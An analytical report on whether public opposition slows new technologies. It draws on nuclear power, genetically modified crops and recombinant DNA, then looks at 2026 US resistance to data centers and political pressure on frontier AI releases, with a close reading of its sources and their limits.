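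An accident can quickly draw public attention to a neglected issue. After the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, wind and rain spread radioactive fallout unevenly over Sweden, which gave researchers an unusually good way to test its effect on voters. Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, compared municipalities and adjusted for their earlier views on nuclear power. Areas with more fallout were more likely to vote for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. Opposition to nuclear power grew mainly among people who followed local news closely, so the fallout seems to have affected votes partly through the press.

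A public vote does not always determine policy. After a 1980 referendum, Sweden's parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010, but the country still runs six.

### Nuclear power

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but many people believe the accident ended the growth of American nuclear power. Poberejsky argues in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that it turned the public against the technology and halted the expansion of the country's reactor fleet.

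Orders for American nuclear reactors collapsed while most of the public still supported building more, so public fear doesn't explain the collapse well. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. In 1977, when orders had collapsed, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants in a CBS News and *New York Times* poll. Approval fell to 46% just after the Three Mile Island accident and to 34% after Chernobyl. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island.

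The main rival explanation is economic. Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and the cost of a reactor more than doubled. Building one took about seven years in 1970 and twelve by the end of the decade. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* adds that utilities had trouble borrowing money and faced competition from coal. By 1983 they had delayed or canceled 100 reactors, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered.

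But opposition may itself have raised costs. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that political scrutiny of American reactors intensified around 1970. When a state government was one standard deviation more active in licensing, the wait for an operating license was about 9% longer. That would add almost 11 months to a ten-year wait, while the utility paid interest on an idle plant. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. High wages or strict planning rules in those states probably don't fully explain the difference, since they should have made coal plants more expensive too.

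A determined minority could therefore have delayed new reactors years before the majority turned against them. Some of the delay may also have improved safety, since reactors that waited longer for a license later had fewer minor incidents than similar reactors licensed faster. These findings are all correlations, and they can't show how many reactors utilities would have built without opposition. Most likely, economics started the decline, opponents made it worse, and Three Mile Island made a recovery much harder.

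The effect on electricity supply came late. Utilities kept finishing reactors they had ordered years earlier, so the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, and the industry's output in the 1980s made it appear to be thriving.

Chernobyl's effect is easier to identify because the accident happened on the same day for every country. *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, an article in Scientific American, calls the accident just one factor in the industry's troubles. World nuclear capacity kept rising afterward, though more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* traces the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies, and finds it was larger in those with big fossil fuel reserves. The delays also kept older, less safe reactors running longer.

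France and Germany responded very differently to similar protests against nuclear power. In March 1974, after the oil crisis, French Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a huge nuclear program without a vote in parliament, and one state-owned utility built the plants. A protester died in clashes with police at Creys-Malville in 1977, but construction continued. In 1981, President François Mitterrand canceled a bitterly disputed plant at Plogoff in Brittany but kept most of the rest of the program. France now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

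West German opponents had more ways to intervene, because state governments issued the licenses and courts could suspend them. In February 1975 protesters occupied a building site at Wyhl, near the French border. A court stopped the work a month later, and the plant never opened. The Greens entered the national parliament in 1983 and the government in 1998, and a law to phase out nuclear power followed in 2002. Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives in 2010 but reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011.

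Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans called the closure a mistake and 34% supported it. Opinion had changed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made energy scarce, but by then the reactors' operators had spent years preparing to shut down.

Unlike France, Germany also had plenty of coal. French officials could argue that the alternative to nuclear power was imported oil. This fits the finding about fossil fuel reserves after Chernobyl, but comparing two countries can't show whether coal or the licensing system mattered more.

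### Genetically modified crops

The first large shipments of genetically modified soybeans reached Europe in 1996. That March, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. Cans of tomato purée made from modified tomatoes still sold well in British supermarkets, where they were clearly labeled and cheaper than their rivals. In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, later judged his experiments flawed. By the end of 1999 the large British supermarkets had removed modified ingredients from their own-brand foods.

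The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in October 1998, without a law requiring it to. Approvals needed the support of member states, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block them until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. The EU resumed approvals in May 2004, after passing those rules. Public opinion still hadn't recovered by 2010, when opponents of genetically modified food outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one in a Eurobarometer survey.

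Americans had similar doubts, but genetically modified crops spread anyway. In a 2001 ABC News poll, 52% of Americans thought modified foods were unsafe to eat and 35% thought they were safe. The Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 to treat such foods much like any others, without special labels, so worried shoppers often couldn't tell what they were buying. Labeling became mandatory nationwide only in 2022. Modified varieties now account for more than 90% of American corn, soybeans and cotton.

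Economic interests, rather than public fear, might explain Europe's policy. The early crops suited large American soybean and corn farms, and an American company, Monsanto, sold many of the seeds. European farmers had less to gain, and European chemical companies sold pesticides that the new crops could replace. These interests probably made the halt easier to maintain. They explain the supermarkets' behavior less well, since shops had no reason to protect pesticide makers.

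The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel didn't rule on whether the crops were safe. The EU then approved many modified crops for import, mostly as animal feed, but hardly any for cultivation. EU farmers grow one, an insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain. A 2015 law let member states ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and 17 of the 28 soon did so across all or most of their territory.

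Some of the research also left Europe. In 2012, the German company BASF announced that it was moving the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina because Europeans did not accept the technology. Europe's refusal greatly reduced use there but had a much smaller effect on the technology's progress elsewhere, and world planting continued to grow.

Europe has been more willing to accept gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the rules for modified organisms also covered edited plants. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt plants whose changes could also have come from conventional breeding. Seed sellers would have to label the exempt plants. Plants edited more heavily, or edited to tolerate herbicides, would stay under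 the old rules. The exemption would apply two years after the law takes effect, so not before 2028. Supporters argued, among other things, that European plant breeders were falling behind American and Chinese ones.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumors in rodents into a relative of a common human gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment because colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

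In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on experiments with genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the plan into binding conditions for its grants in June 1976.

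Scientists began the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments before most people had heard of the subject, so it is a poor example of public fear changing a technology's course. Public alarm came afterward, partly because of the scientists' own warnings.

The clearest case of public fear was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for riskier recombinant DNA experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held crowded hearings, and in July 1976 the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on such work, which it later extended. The council also appointed a review board of residents who had no stake in the research. After months of testimony, the board unanimously recommended letting the work go ahead with some precautions beyond those the NIH required. The council agreed in February 1977, seven months after the moratorium began.

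Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977, but none passed. The NIH began loosening its rules at the start of 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed little or no special approval. One reason was that nobody had fallen ill and tests suggested that the weakened bacteria were unlikely to spread. But scientists had also lobbied hard and companies were beginning to see profits, which may have contributed to the change.

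The rules did affect who succeeded first. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to produce human insulin using DNA copied from human tissue, which required the strictest containment. In September 1978 the team took its experiment to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England, where it failed. Researchers working with Genentech, a California startup, had already succeeded in August, having avoided those restrictions by assembling the insulin gene from chemicals. Their insulin became available to American patients in 1982.

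The loosening happened even though many people were still worried. In a 1986 survey for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, 52% of Americans thought genetically engineered products were at least somewhat likely to seriously endanger people or the environment. But 66% expected genetic engineering to make life better.

### When did the effects last?

Four conditions seem to have helped public fear produce lasting restrictions: officials could refuse approval, people had a substitute for the technology, the feared harm fell on a group that could organize, and no strong foreign rival was pulling ahead.

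| Case | Power to refuse approval | Substitute | Who feared harm most | Foreign rivalry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, Germany | States and courts | Coal, later gas and wind | Neighbors of each plant | Weak | Last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Nuclear power, France | Mostly central government | Imported fuel | Neighbors of each plant | Weak | Most planned reactors built |
| Modified crops, EU | Member states | Ordinary crops | Consumers everywhere | Some trade pressure | Almost none grown |
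| Modified crops, US | Agencies that rarely refused | Ordinary crops | Consumers everywhere | Strong export interest | Over 90% of corn and soybeans |
| Recombinant DNA, US | NIH and some cities | None for much of the research | Neighbors of laboratories | Growing | Delays of months |

The power to refuse approval is the explanation that best fits these cases, particularly when several bodies hold it and any of them can act alone. The availability of substitutes is a less reliable explanation, since ordinary soybeans were available on both sides of the Atlantic. The harm also didn't have to fall on a small group for public fear to have an effect. Neighbors of a reactor are easy to organize, but opponents of genetically modified food were spread across a continent and could act through supermarkets without organizing.

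Nuclear weapons provide better evidence on rivalry. In the 1950s people in many countries feared radioactive fallout from weapons tests, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. But they kept testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Public fear helped change how the rivals tested weapons but didn't end the arms race. Rivalry doesn't always keep a project going, though. In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner amid worries about noise and pollution, even though Britain, France and the Soviet Union were building one. The plane's poor commercial prospects made it easier to give up.

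These are a few well-known cases, and a wider selection might show a different pattern. The conditions also influence one another. For instance, a government that badly wants a technology can take away other people's power to refuse it, as France largely did.

### How ChatGPT changed local officials' views

Local officials hold much of the power to refuse a building, and their opinions of AI changed quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later.

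| Local officials who agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect over the rest of the century to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%. But their views on particular effects, such as job losses and surveillance, did not change significantly, nor did their support for particular policies, such as data privacy rules or a tax on robots. They seem to have become more willing to regulate AI without a clearer idea of how. This fits Wlezien's thermostat model, because AI had suddenly become more capable while the rules had hardly changed.

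The two surveys had different respondents, so they can't show that any individual official changed their mind. Other events that year may have contributed. Hatz and colleagues also found that 57% of the officials thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. By 2026, many local governments were voting on whether to halt data centers.

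## Has opposition to data centers slowed the supply of computing power?

Local opponents have stopped or delayed many proposed data centers in the United States, and in November 2026 they won almost every ballot measure on the subject. There is little sign that their opposition has reduced the computing capacity opening in 2026, because most of the projects that failed were still years from completion. The effect on later years could be larger, especially because Texas, one of the industry's two favorite states, paused new grid connections in August.

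### From land purchase to construction

A data center can take more than four years to go from land purchase to operation, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center capacity, published the analysis. The early steps are usually private. A developer takes an option on land, asks the utility about power and may negotiate tax breaks with local officials, often before residents have heard of the project.

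If local rules reserve the land for farming or housing, the developer must ask the council to rezone it, normally at a public hearing. The developer also needs building permits, an air permit if it plans to burn gas on site, and a grid connection, which now takes seven to ten years in some metropolitan areas. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Developers announce far more projects than they build, and Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project serious only when it has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and permits.

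Residents have the most power before the council votes on rezoning, because the council can still refuse. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Natelli Investments withdrew its plan for a 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests, petitions and a change in the zoning rules. Once officials have issued permits, the developer can generally build under the rules that applied at the time, so a later moratorium may not affect the project. Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for large data centers for 180 days in March 2026, but let two projects that were already seeking permits continue.

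Opponents can still delay a project at an advanced stage by challenging its power supply. Oracle's part of the Stargate program includes a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that was to run on two gas-fired plants. The developer asked for emission limits just below the level that triggers a stricter review, but state regulators found that the plants could exceed those limits. The regulators received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026, but these also needed gas from a new pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029. Opposition slowed each step, though the plan was already vulnerable to delay because it depended on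 an unbuilt pipeline.

Many projects begin in private, and that secrecy itself angers people. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centers. Posts against data centers outnumbered posts in favor by 2.6 to 1. About 43% of the opposing arguments concerned resources such as water and power, and 34% concerned secrecy and disputes over how developers and officials chose sites. Reddit users aren't a representative sample, but the complaints about secrecy suggest that developers who negotiate quietly to avoid opposition may provoke more of it.

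### What the trackers count

Several organizations publish totals of the projects that opposition has disrupted. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects that opponents blocked or delayed. Its first-quarter figures come from *Q1 2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026), and its second-quarter figures from *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026). Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts only cancellations, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). The energy news site Heatmap, which sells data on local opposition, also counts only cancellations in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap, 2026).

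| Organization | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September | Canceled | – | About $130 billion |
| Heatmap | January–September | Canceled | – | At least $260 billion |

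The three quarterly figures from Data Center Watch and Relae can't be meaningfully added, because a delayed project may still open, and one that opponents delayed in the spring and stopped in the summer would count twice. Their sum, $262 billion, happens to be close to Heatmap's total for the year.

Even organizations that count the same thing disagree. Heatmap's figure for cancellations in the third quarter is twice Relae's. Only about 60% of projects disclose how much their developers plan to invest, so a total depends on how many projects an organization finds and what it does about missing values. Heatmap says its own figure is probably too low. (Johnson gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be a mistake, since the third quarter alone came to $64 billion.)

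The totals also can't be compared directly with annual spending. Heatmap mentions its $260 billion alongside the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies are expected to invest this year. The $800 billion is one year's spending, while a canceled project's value is what its developer hoped to spend over several years, so the two figures don't show that opposition has removed about a third of investment. If a county rejects a $20 billion campus that would have taken five years to build, each year's spending falls by about $4 billion, or not at all if the developer builds in the next county instead or never had the money.

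Changes in one organization's count over time are more informative. Heatmap found two cancellations after local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Relae counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Opposition has become more effective at stopping projects, though part of the increase in cancellations must come from the larger number of proposals.

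### Do local restrictions stop construction?

The most detailed study of local resistance is Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*. Jason Miklian of the University of Oslo matched 2,191 data center projects to records of local restrictions, most of them moratoria. Between January 2017 and October 2026, local governments in 445 counties adopted 603 restrictions, 534 of them in 2026. The increase may be somewhat exaggerated, because the systematic search for restrictions ran from May to July 2026 and could have missed older ones that had expired. The compilers of the records also marked 234 of them for further checking.

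Miklian found no data center project in 256 of the 445 counties with restrictions. These governments were apparently preparing for possible future proposals. Still, 27% of counties with a project adopted restrictions, compared with 10% of those without one. Counties with a project were most likely to adopt their first restriction in the month it was announced or the five months after. In each of those months, the chance of a first restriction was 1.76 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The usual monthly chance was about one in a thousand.

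Miklian then examined 898 projects with a known announcement date to see whether early restrictions affected construction. A project counted as facing an early restriction if any government in its county adopted one within six months of the announcement.

| Projects | Number | Construction started by October 2026 | Adjusted difference from projects without an early restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
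| No early restriction | 788 | 47% | – |
| Early restriction | 110 | 16% | −7.9 points |
| Early restriction, earlier opposition on record | 71 | 24% | −1.4 points |
| Early restriction, no earlier opposition on record | 39 | 3% | −20.2 points |

Most of the gap between 47% and 16% comes from the age of the projects. Developers announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, so those had at most ten months to start construction, and many projects that young wouldn't have broken ground anywhere. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to 7.9. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16.8 points fewer construction starts to 2 points more, so the data are consistent with either a substantial effect or none.

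A longer follow-up could change the result in either direction, because only 15 of the projects that faced early restrictions had a full year of records. Some of the others may start once a six-month pause ends, in which case the restriction only delayed them. Others may never start.

Miklian expected restrictions to have the largest effect where residents had already organized, but found the opposite. Just one of the 39 projects in counties with no recorded opposition had started. Miklian suggests that residents often organize only after a developer applies for a permit, when a moratorium on new applications comes too late. Alternatively, people may protest against projects that look likely to happen, and the unopposed proposals may have been too speculative to break ground anyway. The result also depends on four databases of protests and campaigns, which could easily miss a dispute in a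 small town.

Some of Miklian's broader claims go further than these estimates support. He writes in the introduction that restrictions in the first six months are more effective at halting construction than later ones, but the main analysis compares early restrictions with everything else, including projects in counties that never adopted any. The abstract describes a "strong proximity spillover effect" from one county to its neighbors, but Miklian calls the test of this effect inconclusive in the body of the paper. Among neighboring counties that shared an opposition group, the estimated increase was 5.8 points a month, with an interval from −1.2 to 12.7, based on only five adoptions.

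He also argues that local news coverage helps residents resist. By the month a project first appeared in the records, local or regional journalists had covered it in 60% of counties with at least three news outlets and 40% of counties with fewer, so residents in the first group had a better chance of hearing about it in time. But counties with coverage were only slightly more likely to adopt a restriction over the next five months (11 of 82, compared with 10 of 82 without coverage).

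Matching projects and restrictions by county is also imprecise, because a city's moratorium doesn't apply outside the city. Some rules also exempt the disputed project. In Independence, Missouri, for example, a pause on new applications didn't apply to a data center planned by the company Nebius. Developers canceled 24 of the 110 restricted projects, but ten of those cancellations came before the restriction, so it can't have caused them. Six came in the same month as the restriction, and eight came afterward.

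### The November 2026 ballots

Voters decided dozens of local questions about data centers on November 3, 2026, and the published counts differ. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). Fortune counted 45, according to *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (Political Wire, 2026). Fortune and Trapnell, in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026), both found one result that favored the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. Miklian counted 42 questions in eight states and found none that favored the industry.

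Harwood's measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the town could approve any large development, not only a data center. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor, who opposed the measure, objected to treating the vote as a simple referendum on data centers.

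Miklian included only questions specifically about data centers, which is probably why his count leaves out Harwood. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) used a similar rule. The disagreement over whether developers won anything is therefore mostly about definitions. Harwood doesn't account for the different totals, though. They may differ partly because Miklian separately counted four rezoning questions on a single ballot in Wilmington, Ohio.

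Miklian's abstract describes the 42 results as "rejected" data center proposals, which is also a little misleading. Voters approved binding bans, moratoria or conditions on developers in 26 cases and rejected binding permissions or agreements in six. The other ten questions were advisory. Support for the restrictive side ranged from 60% to 88%, with a median of 77%.

Opposition was strong in both Republican and Democratic areas. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024. Support for restriction was 80% in Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77% of the two-party vote, and 82% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 65%.

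These communities aren't representative of the country, because a question usually reaches the ballot only where data centers have become controversial. Many of the measures also cover small places. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures in CNBC's count, and four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Those bans rule out a one-gigawatt campus, at 40 times that limit, but only within the four communities' borders.

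### State governments

A state can block data centers across a much larger area than a town can. Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and proposals for statewide moratoria appeared in 14 states during the first quarter, according to Data Center Watch. Few became law. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, though it would have had little effect on the supply of computing power because developers had planned less than five megawatts there. A proposal in Oklahoma also failed. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers.

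On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers waiting to connect to the state's main power grid, and a halt to new connections until it was complete. The grid operator, ERCOT, expected to finish the audit by December. Data centers and other large users had requested an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to suspend data center permits (Enerdata, 2026, *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns*).

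The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the Texas pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center demand, about 20% of the US pipeline (Walton 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). It also estimated that the delays could cost projects up to $15 billion, according to POWER's *Batch Zero*. But 49.8 gigawatts is more than the capacity of all the world's AI data centers in late 2025, so a large share of that capacity must have been years from opening.

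Public anger was only one reason for the Texas pause. Gaus (2026), in *Data Center Backlash Comes to Texas*, calls the pause community-driven, but a grid operator facing that many requests would have had to sort them somehow. Knuhtsen and colleagues had estimated in June that about three-quarters of the demand then waiting in Texas was "phantom," meaning it would never materialize. An audit that removed these requests could help serious developers connect sooner. Cobler (2026), in *Data center audit lacks specifics*, reports that the industry welcomed the audit and that policy experts doubted it would do much to limit growth.

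Virginia is the industry's other main location. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* notes that the board of Loudoun County, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, voted in September to pause new applications. Before the pauses in Texas and Loudoun County, moratoria had mostly affected places where developers weren't planning to build much.

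### Proposals for a national moratorium

A national moratorium on data centers had few supporters in Congress as late as July 1, 2026, when *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a House committee was preparing energy legislation without one. Four weeks later, the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, threatened to halt construction if Democrats won the House and the technology still had no guardrails, according to *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026). Democrats later won the House.

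On November 17, Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, and other current and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium (Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026)). The proposed AI Data Center Moratorium Act would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed rules for AI, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Congressmen Call For Moratorium On Data Centers* (2026). Most local moratoria, by contrast, give officials time to write rules about noise, water or zoning. The national bill would use the industry's need for compute to pressure Congress and AI companies to accept regulation of the technology itself.

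The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Patteson and Merino (2026) report in *Daily on Energy* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remains firmly opposed to a pause. Republicans lose the chair in January, but President Trump could still veto the bill. A dozen Democrats in Congress support a narrower measure that would limit or ban data centers on public land, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Want to Ban Data Centers On Federal Lands* (2026). That would block Anthropic's 2025 proposal to avoid local zoning by building on public land.

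### How developers respond

Developers often move their projects when they meet opposition. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe developers that withdraw a proposal shortly before a vote, so that opponents elsewhere can't point to a public rejection. These developers then redesign the project, find a friendlier county or choose land outside any town, where they need fewer approvals. The largest companies hold land in several places so that they can switch sites.

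Developers protect the supply of compute by moving projects elsewhere, but threatening to move no longer gives them much bargaining power. Officials who want tax revenue may offer a company better terms to stay, but Miklian points out that residents who don't want a data center are happy to see it go.

Developers also build their own power plants, which avoids the long wait for a grid connection and can address the complaint that data centers raise other people's electricity bills. But gas turbines need air permits and sometimes pipelines, which gives opponents more decisions to challenge, as happened to Oracle in New Mexico.

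Others offer money or public works. Microsoft put $31 million into a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, and leased it back to the city for $10 a year. Such payments can be tiny compared with the cost of a project. Paying all 940 or so residents of Harwood $10,000 each, the median rebate that people wanted in the University of Virginia survey, would cost $9.4 million, well under 1% of the price of a multibillion-dollar data center. The same offer would be expensive in a large suburb. Industry advocates quoted in Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* want developers to communicate better with residents, which would cost even less but wouldn't lower residents' electricity bills.

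Developers can also ask a state to override its local governments. State law determines what councils and counties may regulate, so a legislature that wants data centers can take away local governments' power to refuse them. Miklian counted 438 state bills on data centers, including some that would add restrictions and some that would remove them. Overriding local rules looks politically riskier after the November votes, since many of the places that rejected data centers are Republican areas of Republican-governed states.

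### Investors after the midterms

AI shares fell sharply on November 5, two days after the elections, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), investors worried that the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction. But they also worried about financing and whether AI spending would pay off, and the index was already about 7% below its October record. The election may have contributed to the fall, but nobody can say how much.

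The fall matters for the supply of computing power because AI companies increasingly fund construction by selling shares and borrowing. If investors demand a higher return for the risk that a county will reject a project, opposition could raise the cost of projects even in counties that welcome them. The risk would hurt new developers most, since the largest companies have other income and land in reserve.

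### The effect on total compute

Nobody has published a direct estimate of how much computing power opposition has prevented. The closest substitutes are forecasts for 2026, which conflict. In February, the data firm Sightline Climate said up to half of the world's data center projects due to open that year could face delays. Up to 11 gigawatts of the planned capacity showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The report listed shortages of power and equipment, as well as opposition, as causes.

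Knuhtsen and colleagues reject that figure for the United States. They argue that Sightline relied on public announcements, many from inexperienced developers whose data centers were never going to open in 2026. Sightline estimated that about five gigawatts of the American capacity due that year was under construction, but satellite images showed that the two largest builders alone had more than that underway. SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the data centers that North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. Its forecast for the space they would rent from other builders changed by less than 5%.

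SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts and has an interest in saying its rivals are wrong. Its argument is still persuasive for 2026, because it checked individual sites and a building due to open this year normally got its permits before most of the local restrictions existed. That timing also makes the forecast poor evidence about 2028. The forecast also predates the pauses in Texas and Loudoun County.

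If early restrictions reduced a project's chance of starting by 7.9 percentage points, as Miklian's results suggest, about nine more of the 110 affected projects would have started without them. That is about 2% of the 388 projects that had started. At the pessimistic end of the estimate's interval, the number would be 18, or nearly 5%, and at the other end it would be zero. This rough calculation counts small and huge data centers equally. It also leaves out projects that a council rejected without adopting a broader restriction, and projects that developers never proposed because they expected a fight.

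A shortage of data centers can be converted into a delay if compute keeps growing at a steady rate. Suppose opposition removes a share s of the compute that would otherwise exist on a certain date. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent growth in sales of AI chips, the industry reaches the original level late by:

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(2.5)

If growth then continued at the same rate, losing 2% of computing power would delay the industry by about eight days, losing 10% by six weeks, and losing even half by only nine months. A national moratorium would be much more serious because it would stop the growth.

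How much computing power a cancellation removes also depends on whether chips or buildings are scarcer. If there aren't enough chips to fill the available data centers, canceling a building doesn't reduce total computing power, because the chips go elsewhere. But Koyama and colleagues cite figures from the property firm CBRE showing that less than 3% of North American data center space was vacant in 2025, and that customers had leased over 90% of new capacity before it opened. A cancellation is therefore more likely to matter if chip production grows faster than builders can find sites.

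Developers currently have many more planned sites than they need. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 331 gigawatts of disclosed American projects in early 2026, with about 40%, or 130 gigawatts, under active development, according to the American Public Power Association. American AI data centers may need 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Developers added 36 gigawatts to the pipeline in the first quarter, 19% less than in the previous quarter, and Wood Mackenzie partly blamed a harder regulatory environment. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported that construction starts were still growing rapidly despite delays and moratoria.

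Opposition is most likely to reduce computing power around 2028 and afterward, when many of the projects that counties rejected in 2026 would have opened. Developers have time to replace those sites if most of the country stays open to data centers. This would be much harder if Texas and northern Virginia remained closed, because towns that welcome data centers may not have a gigawatt of power available.

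## Has political pressure slowed frontier AI in 2026?

Political pressure delayed the release of several advanced AI models in 2026, and in November Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next one. The best public models still kept improving at least as fast as before. Rejecting data centers will mostly affect computing power from about 2028, but governments, employees and company leaders can hold back a model within days. By early December they had done this only a few times, and briefly. Most of the proposals to slow AI development were less than three months old, and Congress had passed none of them.

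### Government control over releases

On April 7, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. In June, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework in which labs would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement.

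On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on July 1. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials also decided OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, so OpenAI had to delay its full release and offer it in restricted tiers. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

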